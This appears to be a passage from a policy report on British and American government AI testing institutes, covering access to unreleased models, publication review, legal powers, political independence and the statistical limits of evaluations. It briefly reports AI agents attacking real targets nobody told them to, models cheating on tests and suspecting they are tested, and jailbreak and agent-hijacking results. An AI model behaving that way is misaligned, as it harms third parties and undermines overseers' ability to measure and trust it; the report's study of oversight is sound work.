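| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear; tested by 1 December |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

UK AISI is not known to have published any results for Mythos 5.1, even after the reversal. It is also unclear whether the institute now receives models at the same time as CAISI or has to wait for American officials to finish.

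### How dependence on Washington affects attestation

One advantage of a foreign tester is that it has less reason than a domestic one to protect the industry it examines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI could act as an "honest broker", partly because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, the United States and China. The institute's unwelcome findings about named American models give this argument some support. But the British government wants American companies to invest in the country, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so UK AISI is not completely detached from the industry.

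The disadvantage is that a foreign government can shut UK AISI out. In September the institute had the same expert staff, budget and freedom to publish as in August, but it could not say anything about Mythos 5.1 based on its own tests. British voters and courts had no say in the American decision.

A delay harms attestation less than it harms pre-release testing. Testers need the model before launch so they can find flaws the public could exploit, but a company's files on an incident will probably still exist months later. Anthropic could show UK AISI its unpublished evidence on Mythos 5.1 now, and the institute could still say whether that evidence supports the system card. But customers would already have relied on the company's claims for months.

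American-first testing could also make a British warning more awkward. Suppose US agencies test a model and raise no objection, the developer releases it, and UK AISI then finds it dangerous. If the institute published this finding, it would contradict the developer and imply that American officials had missed the danger or accepted the risk.

Much of UK AISI's work depends on early access, and Washington has shown that it can interrupt that access with a request. The institute may therefore avoid publishing findings that would embarrass the US government. This is an inference from its incentives, and no known source documents the institute dropping or softening a finding for this reason. The nearest documented example of British deference is the NCSC's decision in December to leave to the NSA any questions about who had discovered the encryption weaknesses. But an agency would normally let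 the source of classified information decide what to disclose.

Two of UK AISI's publications are evidence against the inference, because an institute anxious to please Washington could easily have delayed both. The institute published its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report and before the reversal. On 23 October, twelve days after the reported reversal, AISI (2026) published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software in July, and traced part of the cause to failures in the model's alignment.

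However, both publications embarrassed companies, and neither contradicted a US agency. The July incident was also already public, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the institute's second study. A harder test would be whether UK AISI would publish a finding that a model was unsafe after American officials had cleared it. It is not known to have done so.

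Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. They want it to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as supporting British companies that test AI systems and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another dispute, but it would still need to see withheld information in order to attest to it. They also note that the institute would need new legislation to compel companies to share their models. Even then, the US government could still forbid an American company to export a model that British law required it to share.

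## Dependence on developers' consent

Even when the US government does not interfere, UK AISI gets access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. No law lets the institute demand access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill.

CAISI is in much the same position, since no known statute gives it a right to models or documents. President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to compulsion by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department can still restrict foreign access to a model, as it did in June 2026, which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with its officials. But that power belongs to the department and does not entitle CAISI's testers to see anything.

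The main commercial limit on both institutes is that they need developers' consent. A company that dislikes the terms of a test, or expects a bad result, can legally decline it.

### The argument that dependence mutes criticism

An institute that tests unreleased models depends on developers to supply each new one, and a developer can refuse. If public criticism makes a refusal more likely, the institute has a reason to publish less than it knows. Staff can foresee the consequences and soften a report even if no company makes a threat.

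Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI's work centres on access to the most advanced models before release, which only the developers can give.

Companies can also refuse access, and most did in the British AI Safety Institute's first months. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Later that year the institute wrote that it had carried out several pre-deployment tests, so the companies had begun to allow such testing without a new law.

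Refusing has become easier in one respect, because developers can now choose other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. A company that turns UK AISI away can still report outside testing in its system card, as Anthropic did with METR's work on Mythos 5.1.

A developer can also limit a test without refusing it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. UK AISI could not properly test that version, perhaps for an innocent reason such as a shortage of time, so it could not confirm that the fix worked.

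There is much less evidence that criticism leads to refusal. The slow start in 2024 cannot have been a punishment, because the institute had not yet published any test results. The timing was more suspicious in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after UK AISI named Mythos 5 in its August incident report. But American pressure is a likelier explanation, and Anthropic gave the institute Mythos 5.2 before that model's release in November. OpenAI also kept cooperating after UK AISI published unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra.

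No developer is known to have refused either institute access to a model because of something the institute published. But the evidence comes from only two companies over a few months, when both were under unusual public scrutiny after several incidents with their AI agents. Dropping a government tester just after it had criticised them would have looked bad. A company under less scrutiny might find it easier to do so, and outsiders might never learn why.

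The institutes publish less than they know. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, but the institute itself has described very few of them. This silence supports the argument only if fear of losing access explains some of it, because the institute also keeps flaws private to protect users and respect confidentiality.

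One way to look for that fear is to compare how an institute treats companies whose consent it needs with how it treats other companies. CAISI's record fits the argument well because its critical reports all concern Chinese developers, although law and politics could produce the same pattern. UK AISI's record fits less well because it has criticised two of its most important suppliers by name, and at some length, while its access was in doubt.

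The British AI Safety Institute has given itself two roles that can conflict. It wrote in *Early lessons* that outside evaluators can verify companies' claims and can also improve safety by acting as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers". It credited such evaluators with an "absence of conflicts of interest", but a tester that needs a company's permission for its next piece of work has an interest in staying on good terms with that company.

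### Publication review

A developer's right to review an evaluator's text can mean a right only to read a draft, to delay publication, or to redact. Reading a draft lets the developer correct errors and spot accidental leaks. Delaying publication gives it time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but also lets it launch a product while customers are still unaware of the flaw. Redacting lets it remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing.

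Neither institute is known to have published its rules on whether developers may see, delay or shorten its reports, so readers cannot tell whether a developer did so with a particular report. Some reports have appeared two days after a model's release and others about four weeks after, which suggests that the institutes have no standard waiting period. A company could still have reviewed a report before the model's release.

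Some review by the developer is reasonable, because its engineers would notice when a harmless-looking sentence gives away part of a filter's design, while testers who have read about the design may not. But if a company can make cuts without anyone disclosing them, readers cannot tell a weak case from a strong one whose evidence was removed.

### Terms for embedded evaluators

Private evaluators have recently been more open about their terms than governments have. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies for weeks or months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a scheme very close to attestation, in which evaluators see material that the company will not publish and then report "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

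OpenAI announced its own scheme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research groups that study how AI models behave and work internally. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
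| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and employees | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may cut | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
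| What the evaluator may say about cuts | That they happened, and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Neither government institute has published terms that would fill in the last two rows.

An agreement can restrict a report substantially without giving the company a veto. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further requests for access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

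Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI employees, but they cannot publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the scheme, but judges that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

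Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

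The first large test of a redaction right came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October, perhaps because METR and Anthropic had agreed the terms separately.

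Readers of that assessment have to take a lot on trust, but they know that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is and why Anthropic removed it. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The difference may be due to the subject, since rivals would gain more from learning how a company speeds up its research than from learning how its agents misbehave.

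UK AISI and CAISI could publish a similar statement with every report. It would have to say whether the developer had read the text, whether the developer had asked for cuts, and whether those cuts removed important evidence.

### A legal right of access

Publishing the terms would not help when a company refuses to take part. The main remedy for refusal is a law requiring developers to give a government tester access to their models and records.

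British politicians have repeatedly called for AI legislation. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In a December 2025 debate, a speaker regretted that no AI bill was coming that session and called for "a strengthened statutory remit" for UK AISI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). Speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 wanted licences for advanced AI and a legal footing for the institute (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). The same month, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

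A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was more specific in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Statutory access would give UK AISI information to attest to, and introducing independent verification would make some organisation responsible for attestation.

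Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says it wants other countries to accept the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed agreement would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

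This order has a practical case behind it, because the US government could still stop American developers from complying with a British law. A shared rule would also keep companies from favouring whichever country requires the least disclosure. But international agreements take years, while frontier developers release models every few weeks, and agreeing on a principle about human control does not give inspectors the right to read incident files.

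Diplomacy may not be the only cause of the delay. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, published in October, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers have also defended the existing approach. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from September, Lord Wood of Anfield said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's lending software, but it does little about a developer's unpublished test results, which concern a model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

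The European Union already has the kind of power that British committees want. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and this access may include source code. The Next Web reported in August that it can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

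An evaluator with such powers can criticise a company without fear of losing access to the next model. The powers are less useful for informing the public, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and does not oblige them to publish a verdict on each safety claim they check. The Commission could therefore learn a great deal without telling outsiders much. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which leaves room for dispute over unreleased models. The Commission is not known to have published an evaluation under these powers.

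A British or American statute could avoid the first problem by giving the institute the right both to see the evidence and to publish its conclusions. In the United States, such a statute would also supply the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires for disclosure.

Access does not give an evaluator the power to stop a release. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and she raised the idea of mandatory vetting. An attester does not need the power to stop a release, but a developer would take its warnings more seriously if a regulator could act on them.

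Defenders of the voluntary system reply that compulsion would bring less cooperation. A company facing a legal demand may have its lawyers send only the documents the law names, while a willing company can also explain what the documents mean and show testers where its safeguards are weakest. Anthropic, which called its work with both institutes voluntary, described daily contact during critical phases, frequent technical discussions and detailed lists of the requests its filters should block. A statute that produced all of this would be hard to write. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to METR's evaluators as they would to colleagues, and METR's access there is deeper than any a government is known to have obtained by law.

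These examples show how well voluntary access can work at a willing company. It is unclear whether a legal duty would have made it work less well, because no frontier developer is known to have gone through a compulsory evaluation. Anthropic likened its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, and bank staff still explain things to them, partly because a bank gains little by antagonising a supervisor that will stay anyway.

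Voluntary access also varies between companies and over time. OpenAI gave its assessors narrower access than Anthropic had given METR, and Anthropic left UK AISI out of the launch of Mythos 5.1. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave developers free to offer more. The minimum would matter most at a company with something serious to hide, because that company has the least reason to volunteer access.

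## Political independence of the two institutes

Even with a legal right to see developers' files, an institute would still face pressure from its own government. Politicians may want a domestic model to look safe or a rival country's model to look dangerous, and they may be able to influence what an institute tests and publishes. Outsiders can judge how easily a government could do this from five features of an institute:

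- whether a law sets out its duties;
- who appoints and removes its head;
- who sets its budget;
- who clears its publications;
- what rules cover its staff's investments and their past and future employers.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, has strong protection from political interference. A 2011 Act gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, and the finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. Neither AI institute has comparable protection. This means a government could interfere with their work, but showing that one has would take separate evidence.

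### UK AISI's place in government

Parliament has never passed a law setting out what UK AISI must do. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers can change its name, the subjects it works on or its parent department by announcing it, and since 2025 they have done all three. When the UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, it also made that department responsible for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities" AI "holds for growth".

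The UK government has signed partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models UK AISI tests. A damaging report on one of these companies could embarrass the ministers who signed the partnerships.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. Kyle had also "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any source, and had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

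The letter shows how directly a minister can choose what the institute studies. In 2023, the UK government had listed biased outputs among the harms the institute could investigate in its evaluations. If a developer now claimed that its unpublished tests showed no bias against women, checking that claim would fall outside the institute's focus.

Some critics saw the new name as a retreat. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was disappointed. The change came days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI, and amid controversy over signs that the government was paying less attention to safety. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, said it had focused on security from the start.

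The critics were right that bias was dropped from the institute's remit. But Kyle's letter kept the danger of AI systems causing harm without a malicious user. The institute continued that work under its new name, and its most critical reports of 2026 concerned models that attacked targets nobody had told them to attack.

### Changes of director in Britain

Oliver Ilott, a career official, was the first of UK AISI's three directors. In August 2025 he became the technology department's interim director general for AI. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists two responsibilities, "AI opportunities" and the institute, so one official oversaw both the promotion and the testing of AI.

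Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, replacing Ilott, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence.

Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the work of setting up the institute while he was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A Labour government chose him although he had worked for Conservative ministers for years, so party patronage is an unlikely explanation for his appointment.

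His previous job raises more of a question. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the government had made de Zoete its part-time AI and investment adviser in March, to attract foreign investment and help British technology companies grow. He also described himself then as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups". The institute is not known to have published a list of his holdings or said whether he has given up the investment role.

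His first weeks as director were reassuring, however. In September the institute published its unfavourable findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and de Zoete was more open than the Cabinet Office about the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

### CAISI's leaders and its publications

CAISI has no firmer legal basis. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, explains that no law codifies its responsibilities. Congress sets its main budget, a small one at $10 million a year, which gives the centre some protection from the White House. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

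The centre went through two leaders between April and July 2026. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. According to the department's account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it thanked Burns and decided to go in a different direction while he was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

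Burns's recent job at Anthropic was a conflict of interest, but a manageable one. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials off matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, so Burns could have left work on Anthropic's models to colleagues. If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to the company itself. A future director might conclude that a president's opinion of a developer matters more than the evidence about its models.

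Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. It had not done so by early November. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head in the meantime. According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), the Senate confirmed Raman in May as an under secretary of commerce, so the centre's acting head is a senior political appointee.

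Officials have also intervened in what CAISI publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while it implemented Trump's June 2026 executive order. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

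The pause cannot have covered everything, because CAISI published reports on three Chinese models in July and later. Officials may have exempted such reports or cleared them one at a time.

CAISI seems to have stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about the reported change to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) pointed out that Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". No public reply from Lutnick is known.

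ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It also quoted two unnamed former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

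The centre still publishes some work on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. On 24 November the centre requested comments on the draft. The guidance may help other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

### The American name changes

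When Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. NIST (2025) said in its notice that the renamed centre would remain part of the agency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the decision, and MacKenzie described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

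CAISI continued testing, but its remit also includes defending American industry abroad. According to NIST, one of its tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A CAISI report that an American model was dangerous could help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules. CAISI therefore has a motive to keep such a finding private, although there is no public evidence that it has done so for that reason.

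The second change came in autumn 2026, when the federal government began to use "super intelligence", or SI, for what almost everyone else calls AI. ABC News describes it as Trump's preferred term. NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by 30 September, and the White House has a website called *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

The "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" (CAISSI), which UK AISI mentioned in an October post, is CAISI under a new name. NIST's page for it lists nearly the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still links to the July report on GLM-5.2 under the CAISI name. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but "SI systems" in a federal notice about testing are ordinary AI models, and the term doesn't indicate how capable they are.

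### Staff ties to the companies

Both institutes recruit from the companies they test. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was previously governance lead at OpenAI (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Its research director, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI (UKTN, 2024, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*). Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's alignment work. Few people outside these companies have the experience to judge a developer's internal files, so an institute that refused to hire from them would lose much of its competence.

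Rules can limit conflicts of interest. Hogarth, a technology investor, owned shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies when he became chair of the UK institute's predecessor in June 2023. The department's most senior civil servant, Munby (2023), told a House of Lords committee that Hogarth had agreed to safeguards, but she declined to publish the signed statement because it was commercially sensitive. She added that the department's usual conflicts policy and the standard rules on taking jobs after leaving also applied.

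The department published a register of Hogarth's interests a year later. The updated version, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), shows that he served under strict terms. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing if their value rose while he was chair. He also stayed out of decisions on buying from companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner in the investment firm Plural but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

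People with political ties to the institute have since joined Anthropic. Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the company. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the government's adviser on such appointments found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest".

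Neither man was on the institute's staff, and nothing suggests that either influenced a test. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, even after divesting shares. Neither institute is known to publish figures on how many of its staff came from frontier developers or left to join them.

| Feature | UK AISI | CAISI | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of the Cabinet Office | Duties not set out in law; part of NIST | UK government; Transformer |
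| Head | Government appoints the director | Commerce Department appoints the director; it replaced one within days | UKTN; Mitchell |
| Budget | Set by the government; almost six times CAISI's | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan from a federal fund | Transformer |
| Publications | No clearance rules known to be public | No clearance rules known to be public; officials reportedly ordered a pause | Gizmodo |
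| Staff conflicts | Departmental policy and rules on later jobs | Federal ethics rules | Munby, for the UK |

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek is a useful test of how political control affects an institute's work, because the administration ordered the evaluation, set some of its questions and presented the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, describes the work as a response to the AI Action Plan.

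CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Software and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
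| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

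Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The second claim goes well beyond the evidence, since CAISI had tested only one foreign company's products.

The jailbreak result is the easiest to interpret because NIST gives both rates. Fabricating it would also have been risky, since anyone can download R1-0528 and try a common jailbreak on it. The hijacking result is harder to interpret without the underlying rates. A model that is 12 times as likely to obey a malicious instruction might obey 60% of the time when the comparison model obeys 5%, or 6% when the comparison model obeys 0.5%, and a business would worry much more about the first case.

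The cost comparison uses only one American model, so it does not show that American models are generally cheaper. It may also matter little to a company that runs DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own computers. The most relevant American alternative for such a company would be gpt-oss, which is also downloadable, but NIST's summary does not give its results separately.

In its propaganda test, CAISI looked for narratives that favour the Chinese Communist Party because the Action Plan required it to. The test did not penalise models for repeating misleading claims by the US government, so it could not have produced an equally embarrassing finding about an American developer. The finding about DeepSeek may still well be correct.

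### Findings, subjects and tone

There is no public evidence that officials in either country have changed a test result. The best check on CAISI's numbers is UK AISI's work. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading models by eight months, while UK AISI estimated four to seven. CAISI's estimate is more favorable to American developers, but the two institutes did not use identical tests, and the estimates are close enough to make a large distortion unlikely. UK AISI also shared responsibility for the findings on Kimi K3.

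Tone seems to depend on who is writing. Lutnick's remarks on DeepSeek were triumphant, while CAISI's technical report on GLM-5.2 ten months later credited the Chinese model with strengths. Readers can correct for a politician's tone by reading the measurements themselves.

The choice of subject is much harder to correct for, and the evidence of political control over it is strong. British ministers took bias off UK AISI's agenda. American officials ordered work on Chinese propaganda, which later reportedly disappeared from CAISI's reports. All of CAISI's known model reports since June 2025 have been about Chinese products.

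A selection of accurate findings can still leave a false impression. The 8% figure in the DeepSeek report was for a common technique, and UK AISI has repeatedly broken American safeguards with more skilled attacks, so someone who read only that report might wrongly conclude that American safeguards are robust. Likewise, an institute could attest truthfully to some of a developer's claims and still mislead the public if officials had steered it away from others.

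In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that the results apparently had little influence on the decision. CAISI is not known to have published even a brief conclusion, which could have helped outsiders judge whether the evidence supported the government's action.

### The case for staying close to ministers

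Some observers think an institute needs political patrons. ABC News reports the argument that moving the American centre closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Companies see little reason to cooperate with a body that ministers ignore, so it may have nothing to report even if it is free to say what it likes.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Britain. In August 2025 the prime minister made Leung his AI adviser while she kept her job at the institute. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, says she reports directly to him. Transformer argues that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, partly because of such links. It also notes that the developers' system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. However,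 UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, so money may explain the difference just as well as closeness to government.

The autumn 2026 dispute over British access is better evidence, because it reportedly ended after a minister lobbied Washington. An independent body without a minister's support would probably have struggled to get the same result.

An institute can accept a minister's help in getting access without letting the minister control its reports. The Associated Press compares AI testing to the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. That agency is part of the Department of Transportation and still publishes results for named cars. Its task is easier in one respect, because it can buy a car from a dealer without the maker's consent.

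A law could give either institute a similar duty to publish its conclusions on a fixed timetable without moving it from its present department. Writing only CAISI's existing tasks into law would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still pause its reports.

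## How much the institutes' tests can establish

An honest institute, free from government interference, can still be wrong about a model. In 2024 the British AI Safety Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before its methods would bring out abilities close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. It has since measured several reasons for the gap: tests stop too early, and models cheat and often suspect they are being tested.

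### Successes and failures as evidence

A tester who watches a model break into a practice network knows that the model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, misused a tool, refused the task or not really tried. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts in which staff found quality problems, including refusals and tool faults.

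A model can also fail a test by chance. If it fails a task ten times out of ten, the tester can't rule out a success rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every twenty such tests. After 100 straight failures the equivalent figure is about 3%, which might still be enough for an attacker who can easily keep trying. Tests by human experts give even weaker evidence, because they usually try each scenario only once, as the institute wrote in 2024. It had also found that performance varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so weakness at one kind is poor evidence of weakness at another.

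The hacking results of December 2026 show why a model's success is easier to interpret than its failure. Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as the most difficult the institute had built. More time or better software might have improved the models' results, but would not change the conclusion that they could break in. If they had failed, readers would have needed to know how long the institute let them try. Even a success counts only if the model solved the task by the intended route.

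### Limits on computing

Testers normally cap how many tokens, or short pieces of text, an AI agent may read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that when the institute raised the cap to 50 million tokens per attempt, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. As an illustration, the institute wrote that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold for dangerous ability.

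*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to as many as 12 models and seven sets of tasks. The hacking part used 71 capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a challenge and 100 million per attempt at the network attack. Models received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded, but no hints about partial progress.

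AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts these results into task lengths, measured by how long a skilled human would need. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. An institute that stopped at 2.5 million tokens could have wrongly reported, in good faith, that no model could reliably do a full day's hacking.

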